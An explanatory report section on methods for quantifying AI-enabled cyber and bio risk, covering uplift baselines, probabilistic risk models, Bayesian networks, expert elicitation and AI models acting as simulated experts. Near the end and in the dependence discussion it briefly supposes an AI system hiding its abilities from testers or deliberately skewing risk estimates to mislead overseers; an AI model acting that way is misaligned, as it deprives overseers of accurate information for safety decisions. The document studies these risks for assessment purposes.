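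The logs are good evidence that the gang used AI but weaker evidence of uplift, because no comparison group of criminals attempted the same theft without AI. Anthropic's investigators judge uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but they have to estimate what the gang would otherwise have managed, and similar gangs were stealing data long before they had AI agents. The investigators also see only what people did with Claude, and a gang might have done the harder half of the job with another company's model.

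Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and warns that they are not typical. An assessor can learn from them which pathways criminals already use, but a rise in the number of cases from one report to the next could reflect more crime, better detection or a longer report. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models, possibly because the models' safeguards work or because criminals using them were harder to detect.

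### The vanishing baseline

All of these comparisons need a baseline without AI, which is becoming harder to find. To create one in 2025, Active Site had to block AI tools on its volunteers' devices and across its network, including the AI summaries in search results. Even so, four of the 76 people in the internet group reported sometimes using AI. Few people outside a trial work under such restrictions, so the internet group's results mostly show what novices could do before AI tools became common.

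Crime statistics have the same problem. If ransomware attacks rise by 30% in the year after a new model's release, the model may be responsible, but criminals also had older models and defenders had better tools. Analysts cannot observe the same year with any one of these factors removed.

Researchers can instead compare a new model with the AI that people already have. This measures only the new model's added effect, so a series of small increases can hide a large total increase. Suppose 5% of novices can complete some dangerous task without AI, and each year's models make success 1.25 times as likely as the previous year's did. Researchers running a trial each year would find only a modest increase each time, probably too small to be statistically significant. After five years, the success rate would be 5% × 1.25⁵, or about 15%, which is three times the original rate.

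People can notice that only if someone measured the original 5% and kept the task unchanged. Active Site's 6.6% is one of the few such measurements for laboratory work, but its volunteers had received four hours of training in how to use AI before the researchers divided them into groups.

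## Risk models that put numbers on harm

A quantified risk model connects the steps that lead to a harm, whereas an uplift trial measures one of those steps and an incident record counts some of the harms that result. The assessor estimates how likely each step is and how much damage would follow, then calculates the expected harm per year. This works even for a harm that has rarely or never happened, provided the assessor can estimate these quantities.

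### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers faced this problem in 1972, when the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited MIT professor Norman Rasmussen to estimate the chance of a major reactor accident. He had no accidents to count, because no large American power reactor of the type he was studying had melted its fuel. Wellock recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that Rasmussen proposed to calculate the probability of each chain of component failures and add the probabilities together.

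Some invented figures show the idea. Suppose a large cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of a reactor's operation, the emergency cooling then fails 1 time in 100, and the containment building then leaks badly 1 time in 10. The probability of the whole sequence is:

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor per year

Engineers can estimate how often a plant's pipes, pumps and valves fail even if they have never seen a whole accident, because these parts sometimes fail without causing one.

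The project took three years and cost about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken it over, published the results in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400). Rasmussen's team put the average American's chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion a year with 100 plants running, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a motor accident. They thought their probabilities might be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction.

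Critics attacked these calculations so vigorously that the NRC set up an outside review in 1977, which produced Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues' *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978). According to an NRC account, the group could not determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. Lewis told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that his group had nevertheless commended the method. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which defended the study's numbers, argued that the average result was probably 12 times too pessimistic, but agreed that the uncertainty was understated, with error bars too small by a factor of 13.

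According to the NRC's own history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the study seemed likely to become irrelevant until a major reactor accident restored its relevance. The agency now uses the method, called probabilistic risk assessment, together with qualitative engineering judgement. Its historians fault Rasmussen's team for presenting very low probabilities in the executive summary with more confidence than the limited data could support. AI risk modellers have even less data, so they are at greater risk of making the same mistake.

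### Six steps from a scenario to a sum of money

Murray and colleagues adapted this approach to AI. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios to model, each with an actor, a target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that an expert could estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for a baseline world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as its scores on standard tests.
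5. Estimate how each quantity changes as the indicator rises.
6. Combine the estimates, with their uncertainty, into a total for the scenario.

The second step produces four factors, which multiply to give the expected harm:

Expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is itself a product, because an attack has several steps and the attacker must complete all of them:

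P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The second term, for example, is the probability that the attacker completes step 2 given that he has completed step 1.

Suppose 100 ransomware gangs attack dental practices, and each makes 10 attempts a year. To succeed, a gang has to get into the network (probability 0.4), avoid the security software once inside (0.5) and lock the records of a practice that cannot restore them (0.5). The probability of success is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10. If each successful attack costs the practice $50,000, the expected harm is $5 million a year.

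Now suppose every gang can use the ransomware model. The three steps become somewhat easier, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, so the probability of success rises to 0.18. The other factors also rise a little:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per gang each year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Probability of success | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
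| Damage per success | $50,000 | $60,000 | 1.2 |
| Expected harm per year | $5 million | $19.4 million | 3.9 |

No factor even doubles, but the expected harm almost quadruples. An assessor who looked only at the probability of success would miss more than half of the increase. (Since the factors multiply, a fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms. The probability of success then accounts for 43% of the increase, the number of attempts for 30%, and the other two for 13% each.)

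The fourth and fifth steps connect such a calculation to a particular AI system. Murray and colleagues rank the tasks in a test by difficulty and pick about five. For each task, they ask experts how likely a gang would be to complete a given step of the attack if it had an AI system that could reliably solve that task but none of the harder ones. These estimates form a curve that relates test score to probability. When a new system comes out, its developer can run the test and read the probability off the curve. This is the closest AI assessors have come to a toxicologist's dose-response curve, but its points come from expert judgement instead of observation.

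### Carrying the uncertainty through

Because none of the inputs is known exactly, Murray and colleagues replace each number with a probability distribution, much as Kaplan and Garrick replaced a single probability with a curve.

These models use the beta distribution for probabilities, since it only allows values between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape, and its mean is α ÷ (α + β). With α = 2 and β = 18, the mean is 0.10, and the curve roughly describes the belief of someone who has seen 2 of 20 attacks succeed. With α = 20 and β = 180, the mean is the same, but the curve is much narrower because it reflects roughly 200 observed attacks.

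Quantities such as the number of gangs have no natural upper limit, so for these they use the PERT distribution, which has a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*. Its mean is:

Mean = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

If the damage from an attack is most likely $40,000 but could be anywhere from $10,000 to $250,000, the mean is $70,000. Experts tend to report the most likely value, so an assessor who multiplied those values together would often get too low a total.

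Monte Carlo sampling combines the distributions. A computer draws one value for each factor at random, favouring the more plausible values, and multiplies them. One draw might have 80 gangs, 12 attempts each, a 7% success rate and damage of $40,000 per success, for a total of $2.7 million. The next might have 150 gangs, 9 attempts each, a 16% success rate and damage of $70,000 per success, for a total of $15.1 million. After thousands of draws, the assessor has a spread of totals. If 8% of them exceed $20 million, the model gives an 8% probability that the expected harm is more than $20 million a year.

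The spread reflects the experts' uncertainty about the yearly average, but not random variation from year to year. It also gives little information about rare disasters. Suppose 999 successful attacks in 1,000 cost $50,000 each, but the other one spreads through shared software and costs $100 million. The average cost per attack is then about $150,000, and the expected harm in the baseline case is $15 million a year instead of $5 million. An expert picturing an ordinary attack could easily leave out the $100 million case. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably understates risk where extreme losses make up much of the total, and they recommend modelling those losses separately.

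### When the steps move together

Multiplying the average probabilities of several steps gives the right answer only if the steps are independent. Suppose an attack has two steps, and the assessor does not know how much the ransomware model helps with either. For each step, the probability of success is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, so the average is 0.5. If the two uncertainties are independent, the attack succeeds with an average probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

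But a model that is good at breaking into networks is probably also good at avoiding the software that guards them. If both probabilities are high or both are low, the average is:

½ × (0.8 × 0.8) + ½ × (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.34

The error grows with the number of steps. For five steps of this kind, the average probability of success is 3% if they are independent and 16% if they move together.

A Bayesian network lets the assessor include such connections. It is a diagram in which each variable is a node, and arrows show which variables influence others. Each node has a probability for each of its possible states, given the states of the nodes that point to it. In this example, a node for the model's hacking skill would have arrows to both steps. The assessor can also update the probabilities when evidence arrives. If a test shows that the model can complete the first step, the probability that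 it is highly skilled rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the probability that it completes the second step rises from 0.5 to 0.68. The formula for success also uses 0.68 for the second step, which gives 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34.

Dependence between factors also widens the range of possible totals. Suppose each of the four factors in the ransomware calculation could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the $5 million total could be wrong by a factor of about four, giving a range of $1.3 million to $20 million. If all four errors go in the same direction, the total could be wrong by a factor of 16, giving a range of $0.3 million to $80 million. An assessor who wrongly assumes independence can therefore understate the uncertainty, as Lewis's group found the reactor study had done, even with a good estimate of every factor.

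Touzet and colleagues point out that many published attempts to quantify AI risk pay too little attention to how the quantities in a model depend on one another. Murray and colleagues account for some of this dependence by asking experts for the probability of each step given success at the previous one, and by linking steps to shared test scores. But they do not connect the probability of success to the number of attackers, although easier attacks would presumably attract more attackers.

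They also point out that if testers failed to draw out an AI system's full ability, or the system hid it, the estimates for every step in every scenario would be too low at once. This connection between the estimates could outweigh the others they identify.

Adding every connection takes a lot of work, because a model with five quantities has 10 pairs that might be related, and a model with ten has 45. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independence, which they consider "rarely justified". They also warn that estimates of the connections may be too uncertain to improve the model. A sensible compromise is to model one or two strong common causes, such as the AI system's general skill, and check how much the answer changes.

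### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed use of the six steps so far. It covers nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by the most capable states. The scenarios in between are data theft, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that overwhelm a website with traffic, ransomware against small and large firms, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites.

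For each scenario, the researchers compared three situations: attackers without useful AI, attackers with the best AI of October 2025, and attackers with AI that could solve every task in two sets of hacking tests. The two sets are Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The best results the researchers used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

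The AI of the time increased the modelled expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for phishing, where AI could help write personal messages and gather information about the victims. In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, while in others it made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging, which supports estimating all four factors.

Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms. One explanation is that unreliable AI tools would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, but part of the fall appears to be an artefact of how the estimates were made. Human experts estimated AI's effect only for ransomware against small firms. For the other scenarios, an AI system simulated several experts. In the two scenarios where damage fell, these simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical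 ranges than the baseline had, which cut off the high values and lowered the average. Attackers could also stop using an AI tool that didn't help them, so the falls are weak evidence that AI makes either crime less dangerous.

The size of the estimates also depended on the choice of experts. For ransomware against small firms, the human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which they offer as a starting point for criticism. They think comparisons within and between scenarios may be more useful.

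The figures for "the best AI" are also out of date. In May 2024 a leading model solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks, and within a year and a half the best score had more than quadrupled. Progress has continued since. METR found that the length of tasks models can complete doubles about every four months, which would imply an elevenfold increase between October 2025 and December 2026. The estimates for AI that solves every task are therefore probably a better guide to the present than the ones labelled as current. Total risk in those estimates is significantly higher still. But the risk models rely on test scores, so they can't show how risk changes after AI systems saturate both tests.

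### A network built around a threshold

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) want to know whether the risk from an AI system has crossed a threshold that should trigger a response, such as a pause in deployment or an audit, whereas Murray and colleagues follow an attack from start to finish and calculate the damage. Jackson and colleagues propose breaking the description of the threshold into variables and connecting these in a Bayesian network. One node might be the quality of the malicious software that AI can write, with "expert-level" as one of its states.

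Estimates for the nodes can come from evidence such as tests, records of past attacks and expert opinion. An assessor can give an expert's estimate the weight of a certain number of observations. Suppose an expert thinks 30% of AI-written phishing campaigns would get past a company's filter, and the assessor gives this opinion the weight of 20 campaigns, so it counts as 6 successes in 20. If records then show 6 successes in 10 real campaigns, the combined estimate is 12 in 30, or 40%. As records accumulate, the expert's opinion has less effect on the estimate.

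Defences can be nodes too, so the network can represent a change in the balance between attackers and defenders. But it can need many probabilities. If five nodes with three possible states each point to another node, that node needs a separate set of probabilities for each of the 243 combinations of their states. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so they cannot directly represent attackers and defenders responding to each other.

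The Murray team's method is more developed, with estimates for nine scenarios, while Jackson and colleagues illustrate theirs with a case study of phishing. The Murray method is better suited to choosing between safeguards, because it shows where an attack is easiest to stop, while the Jackson method is better suited to deciding when to act, provided someone has set a risk threshold. An assessor could also use both on the same scenario. Agreement between models built on different assumptions would offer some reassurance, and if they disagree, the assessor can look for the assumption responsible. Weather forecasters combine models in a similar way, although they can check their forecasts the next day and risk assessors can't check theirs as quickly.

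### Defenders who stand still

All of these calculations apply to one point in time, and their results change as attackers and defenders adapt to each other. In the ransomware example, dental practices that lose money will buy better backups. If that halves the probability that a gang can lock records the practice cannot restore, from 0.6 to 0.3, the expected harm with AI falls from $19.4 million to $9.7 million. Murray and colleagues left such responses out of their cyber models because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders.

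They also assume that attackers can get around an AI company's safeguards. If only half the gangs succeeded, and the rest carried on as before, the expected harm would be about $12.2 million. Both assumptions raise the estimate, which may be appropriate for a cautious assessment but not for a forecast.

Correcting a model only for changes in defense would be a mistake, because attackers adapt too. The ransomware group Cl0p used to lock its victims' files as well as steal them, but now it increasingly just steals them, and backups do nothing against theft. An assessor could simulate attackers and defenders who react to each other, but every reaction requires more numbers that nobody has measured. Updating a simple model frequently is more practical, as long as somebody has the time and money to do it.

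### Scenarios outside the model

A total for nine scenarios leaves out every other kind of attack, and the same problem occurs inside a scenario. Suppose a gang can get into a network through an out-of-date program, with probability 0.3, or a fake login page, with probability 0.2. If the two are independent, the probability that at least one works is:

1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44

An assessor can add a "leak", the probability that some unlisted route works. A leak of 0.1 would raise the total to 0.50. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity but acknowledge that they have not found every route.

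Multiplying a baseline by the uplift from AI does not work for attacks that have never happened. If no amateur hacker has ever attacked a uranium processing plant, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and any multiple of zero is zero. The assessor has to estimate the new number directly, without historical data. This matters less for ordinary cybercrime, where most of next year's attacks will probably resemble this year's, than for the catastrophes that governments worry about most. Loss of control is even harder to estimate, because it cannot happen without an AI system and so has no baseline.

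### Invented inputs

Critics can object that a model full of guesses produces only a more elaborate guess, which looks like a measurement because it is expressed in dollars. This objection is stronger for AI than for nuclear power. Rasmussen's team could draw on growing operating data about reactor components, but even the individual steps of AI-assisted attacks are mostly unobserved. Criminals do not publish their failures, victims often conceal attacks, and only some of the attacks that become public can be traced to a particular tool.

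Murray and colleagues reply that the alternative is usually a guess that nobody can check. Two experts may agree that AI gives "significant" help to ransomware gangs when one means 20% more damage and the other means ten times as much. A model exposes that disagreement and the step that causes it. A model can also be useful when its total is wrong. One model may put the damage at $5 million and another at $50 million, but if both show that backups would prevent more of it than better login security, a government can decide which to subsidise.

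That defence works for comparisons, but not for justifying the release of an AI system whose expected harm is just below a limit. A tenfold error, no larger than the gap between the human and simulated experts, would reverse the decision to release. More detail in the model may not help. Participants in a workshop that Jackson and colleagues organised doubted that current data justify very complex models, since extra steps can make an estimate look more accurate even though it depends on more guesses.

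Better inputs would help more, and researchers could get some of them now. They could use a risk model to predict the result of an uplift trial, publish the prediction before the trial starts and then compare it with the result. This would test only a few steps of an attack, but they are the steps experts now have to guess at. Security companies could test some of the larger claims. One of the models by Murray and colleagues predicts that ransomware gangs will each launch substantially more attacks once AI can solve all the BountyBench tasks, an increase large enough for companies that track the gangs to notice. If AI reaches that level and the increase does not appear, either the model is wrong or defenders have improved in ways it left out.

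## Expert judgement where data are missing

A risk model needs numbers that nobody has measured, such as the chance that a gang with a particular AI system gets into a dental practice's network. Assessors can ask specialists, but if they just phone a few, the result will depend on who answers, how each person understands the question and whether they already know what a more senior colleague thinks. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgements from experts, along with the uncertainty around them. It leaves a record of what each expert estimated and why, but it produces no new data about attacks.

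### Anonymous rounds

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Every expert gets the same briefing and privately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. A facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values. The experts then revise their answers, usually over two or three rounds.

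Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous professor. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the rounds also remove disagreements that are only misunderstandings. One expert may use "got in" to mean that a gang has an employee's password, while another means that it controls the server. They can discover this difference by reading each other's reasons.

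Formal expert elicitation is slow and expensive. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, estimate that a typical three-round study takes three to four months and that experts may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. A US government assessment of five nuclear plants involved several hundred experts and took several years.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi in which experts talk to each other between two rounds of private estimates. For each quantity, they give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest.

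The last question matters because people tend to give ranges that are too narrow when asked for, say, a 90% range. Under IDEA, experts choose a range first and then state how confident they are that it contains the true value. Two experts might both put the chance of getting into the network between 0.3 and 0.7, one with 60% confidence and the other with 95%. The analyst would fit a wider distribution to the first expert's answers.

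### Weighting experts by their record

The simplest way to combine a panel's answers is to average them, which gives a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, tests the experts first. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes how it works. The experts answer "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. For each question, they usually give three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

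These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. Over 20 seed questions, the true answers should land in the four ranges about 1, 9, 9 and 1 times. The method measures how far the actual counts depart from that:

D = 2 × Σ nₖ ln(nₖ ÷ eₖ)

Here nₖ is the number of true answers in range k, and eₖ is the expected number. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. A second score, the information score, rewards narrow ranges. The product of the two scores determines the expert's weight.

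Suppose a police analyst and a security consultant estimate the chance that a gang with the ransomware model gets into a practice's network:

| | Police analyst | Security consultant |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four ranges | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 3, 7, 7, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.974 | 0.105 |
| Information score | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Product of the scores | 0.974 | 0.210 |
| Weight | 82% | 18% |
| Estimated chance of getting in | 0.3 | 0.7 |

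With equal weights, the combined estimate is 0.5, which gave an expected harm of $19.4 million a year in the earlier ransomware calculation. With performance weights, the estimate is 0.82 × 0.3 + 0.18 × 0.7 = 0.37, and the expected harm falls to $14.4 million. A developer with a limit of $15 million would therefore release the model under performance weights but not under equal weights.

The consultant gave narrower ranges, but the true value fell outside them six times in 20, when two were expected. Cooke's method can also exclude experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off. Without the consultant, the total would be $11.7 million.

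Some evidence suggests that the scores reflect real expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution scored significantly better than their students on technical questions. The paper also raises doubts about a comparison of performance weights with equal weights. The researchers scored the combined answers with the same formula and seed questions they had used to set the weights, so the comparison may have favoured Cooke's method.

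More seed questions would make the scores more reliable, but they take up experts' time, as *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes. Extra questions help less if their answers are correlated. Calleo shows that a single shared surprise can then make every expert look badly calibrated. In simulations of such cases, a test that should have rejected 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

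Related seed questions are likely to be a problem for AI. An obvious set would ask what score the best model will reach on each of 20 tests by the end of the year. If AI progress speeds up, most of the answers will be higher than expected, and a good expert may lose nearly all her weight because of one mistake about the pace of progress. Calleo's corrected scores remove most of the excess rejections, but to use them analysts have to estimate how strongly the questions are related. Adding questions about police records, ransom payments and network defences would also help.

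### Nine experts on ransomware

Murray's team, which included several people from the research organisation SaferAI, used the IDEA protocol for their risk model of ransomware attacks on small firms. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts answered alone, met in an online workshop run by superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), and then answered again. A single risk model with ten quantities and five levels of AI capability required 50 sets of estimates from each person. This workload probably explains why 34 people didn't take part, and those who had the time may not be typical of the field.

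The nine experts agreed more closely on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack. They also disagreed more about the quantities when the AI system was more capable. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, whereas the number of attackers has no upper limit.

They also checked whether experts expressed more uncertainty when their best guesses were further from the group's average. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between that distance and the width of the expert's ranges. The correlations varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. The expert at 0.08 was about as confident when disagreeing with the group as when agreeing. Such a low score may reflect poor judgement, but an expert with good private information would get the same score and might be right.

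A few answers were plainly odd. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. Facilitators can catch mistakes like these, but differences in how experts picture the scenario are harder to see. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a discussion of such models, one modeller warns that experts often interpret even very narrow questions differently.

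### AI models in the role of experts

Because human panels are slow, Murray and colleagues also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware scenario, its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%.

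The risk model multiplies the quantities, so if three of them are each half the correct value, the total is an eighth of the correct value. The simulated experts also sometimes expected a more capable AI system to help criminals less than a weaker one, even though they had been told that the stronger system could do everything the weaker one could.

Other researchers have found low estimates too. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five AI models rated cybersecurity risks in 18 scenarios, and their average ratings were consistently lower than those of senior and specialist professionals. The professionals may have been too pessimistic, because neither study had true values to compare with.

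Lorenz and Fritz therefore started with quantities they could check. They took published results from three sets of hacking tests, hid the score of one AI system at a time and asked simulated panels to estimate it from the other systems' scores. For panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimated and actual scores was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was about 5 or 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for averaging the other scores. When the researchers hid the names of the systems and tests, the estimates became little better than noise. The panels were therefore using relevant knowledge and not just patterns in the numbers.

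These results are good, but the problem was an easier one. A panel can use the test scores of 19 AI systems to estimate the score of a twentieth, whereas no comparable table exists for ransomware gangs. The simulated experts also judged their own uncertainty poorly, since their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39 to 80% of cases.

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three human studies. One was a pilot for the SaferAI work, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), in which two human panels estimated how likely attackers were to develop working malicious software with AI help. The two panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1 differed from the closer panel by 5. This is limited evidence that GPT-5.1's estimates were accurate, because at least one of the human panels must have been substantially wrong.

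The simulated panels did worse at estimating numbers of attackers and at forecasting far into the future. In a study of sea-level rise, their median estimates for 2050 under strong warming were about half the human median. But such gaps are easier to investigate with simulated panels than with human ones, because simulated panels can easily be run again. In the ransomware study, the AI panels' estimates of ransom payments were strangely low. Their written reasoning showed that most had multiplied the typical payment of $550,000 by the 30% chance that a victim pays, when the question was about the payment alone. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran it again, and GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median.

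### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

Biology has the largest body of such forecasts. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

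Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. Based on the experts' own answers, the risk was then closer to 1.5% than 0.3%.

The experts also thought safeguards could remove most of the increase. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass the safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers.

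A later study tested forecasters on the step between a good test score and a dangerous person. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result of the Active Site trial, in which novices attempted laboratory work with and without AI:

| Median prediction of how many would finish the core tasks | Without AI | With AI |
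|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

AI passed the virology test years earlier than most forecasters expected, but it then helped novices in the trial much less than forecasters expected. The 1.5% estimate depends on how much a high test score helps someone make a weapon, so the trial is a reason to doubt the estimate. But it is only one trial, and it was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate.

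Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This modest change seems right for one noisy trial of models that were already ageing. The forecasters also said that if a repeat with newer models found 25% success with AI and 5% without, they would put the risk at 0.7%.

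### Panels on wider catastrophes

A median does not show how much experts disagree. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the outbreak estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. When estimates vary this widely, the choice of average matters a great deal. If five experts answer 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median is 0.3% but the mean is 2.3%.

This may be one reason why two recent panels are hard to reconcile. Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi in late 2025 with 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. Catastrophes included more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, as well as harms without a price, such as the collapse of democracy. If organisations and governments carried on as usual, the mean estimate of the probability of catastrophe within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest, at 21.5%, for AI with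 dangerous capabilities.

If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The risks overlap, so the panel's answers imply a lower figure, but still a substantial chance of catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues describe the estimates as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. The estimates are probably more useful for ranking the risks than for deciding whether any of them is acceptable.

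The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that used a much lower threshold, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050, the median superforecaster gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%.

The same survey asked experts how likely it is that, by 2100, AI will cause the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Nobody will be able to check those estimates in time to use them, but a forecast of cybercrime is easier to check. Experts expected losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025, to reach $25 billion in 2026 with slow progress and $31 billion with rapid progress.

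### Too few people who know both subjects

The experts at the workshop on risk modelling thought that useful estimates require people who understand both the hazard and AI, and that such people are very rare. A virologist may not know what the latest models can do, and an AI researcher may never have worked in a biology lab. Jackson and colleagues expect practical knowledge of AI to spread, which would help in a few years but not in time for the next model release.

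Generalist forecasters are a possible substitute for specialists. In the Active Site study, the superforecasters' predictions were closest to the actual result and the virologists' were furthest from it, perhaps because people who work in laboratories every day forget how hard the work is for a beginner. But the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The workshop participants also doubted that good general judgement would be enough for very technical questions, such as how much an AI system helps with one step of a cyberattack. Murray's arrangement uses both groups, with specialists making the estimates and superforecasters challenging their reasoning.

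### Agreement without accuracy

Delphi rounds usually bring experts closer together, but they can converge on a wrong answer. More experts help only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each expert's error has a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ. The error in the average of n experts then has a standard deviation of:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

Suppose each expert's estimate has an error with standard deviation σ. If the errors are independent, averaging nine experts' estimates reduces the standard deviation to σ/3. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces it only to 0.75σ with nine experts and 0.71σ with 272. Experts who read the same papers and follow the same AI companies probably share many errors.

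Forecasts of AI progress suggest that this happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups had underestimated progress on three well-known tests of AI. Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the median forecast about right on two tests and fairly close on two more, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, one of the two tests that Murray's risk models rely on.

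Defenders of elicitation can reply that it was never meant to produce agreement. A good Delphi study shows where experts still disagree after they have understood each other, and assessors can then look for evidence on those points. Assessors can also include some questions whose answers will be known within a year, and give less weight to a panel that gets them badly wrong. Good judgement on near-term questions may not carry over to catastrophes, but testing it is better than counting how many experts agree.

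### AI as judge of AI

Jackson and colleagues call the use of simulated experts circular, because the system estimating the risk is the same kind as the system being assessed. In the SaferAI study, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the experts and also had the highest Cybench score. If a model underrates what such systems can do, its risk estimate will be too low, and it is unlikely to detect the cause. A more capable model might even skew its answers deliberately.

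The practical case for simulated panels is that human experts cannot fill in thousands of estimates, so the alternative is often no estimate. Assessors can also check a simulated panel. Murray and colleagues had a human expert review every value for plausibility, and Lorenz and Fritz compared different AI models. In the ransomware study, changing the underlying model moved first-round estimates by 4.8 percentage points on average, while changing the expert role moved them by 2.4. One model playing five roles is therefore a poor substitute for five people, and a panel should use models from several companies. Even these models may share errors because developers train them on much of the same text.

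Policymakers may trust a human panel more than an equally accurate AI panel. For ordinary cybercrime, it seems reasonable to have AI models produce the many routine estimates while people concentrate on the few that most affect the total. The case for using AI estimates is much weaker for loss of control, where one of the quantities to estimate is how likely an AI system is to mislead its overseers. A model inclined to mislead them would have a reason to give a low estimate.

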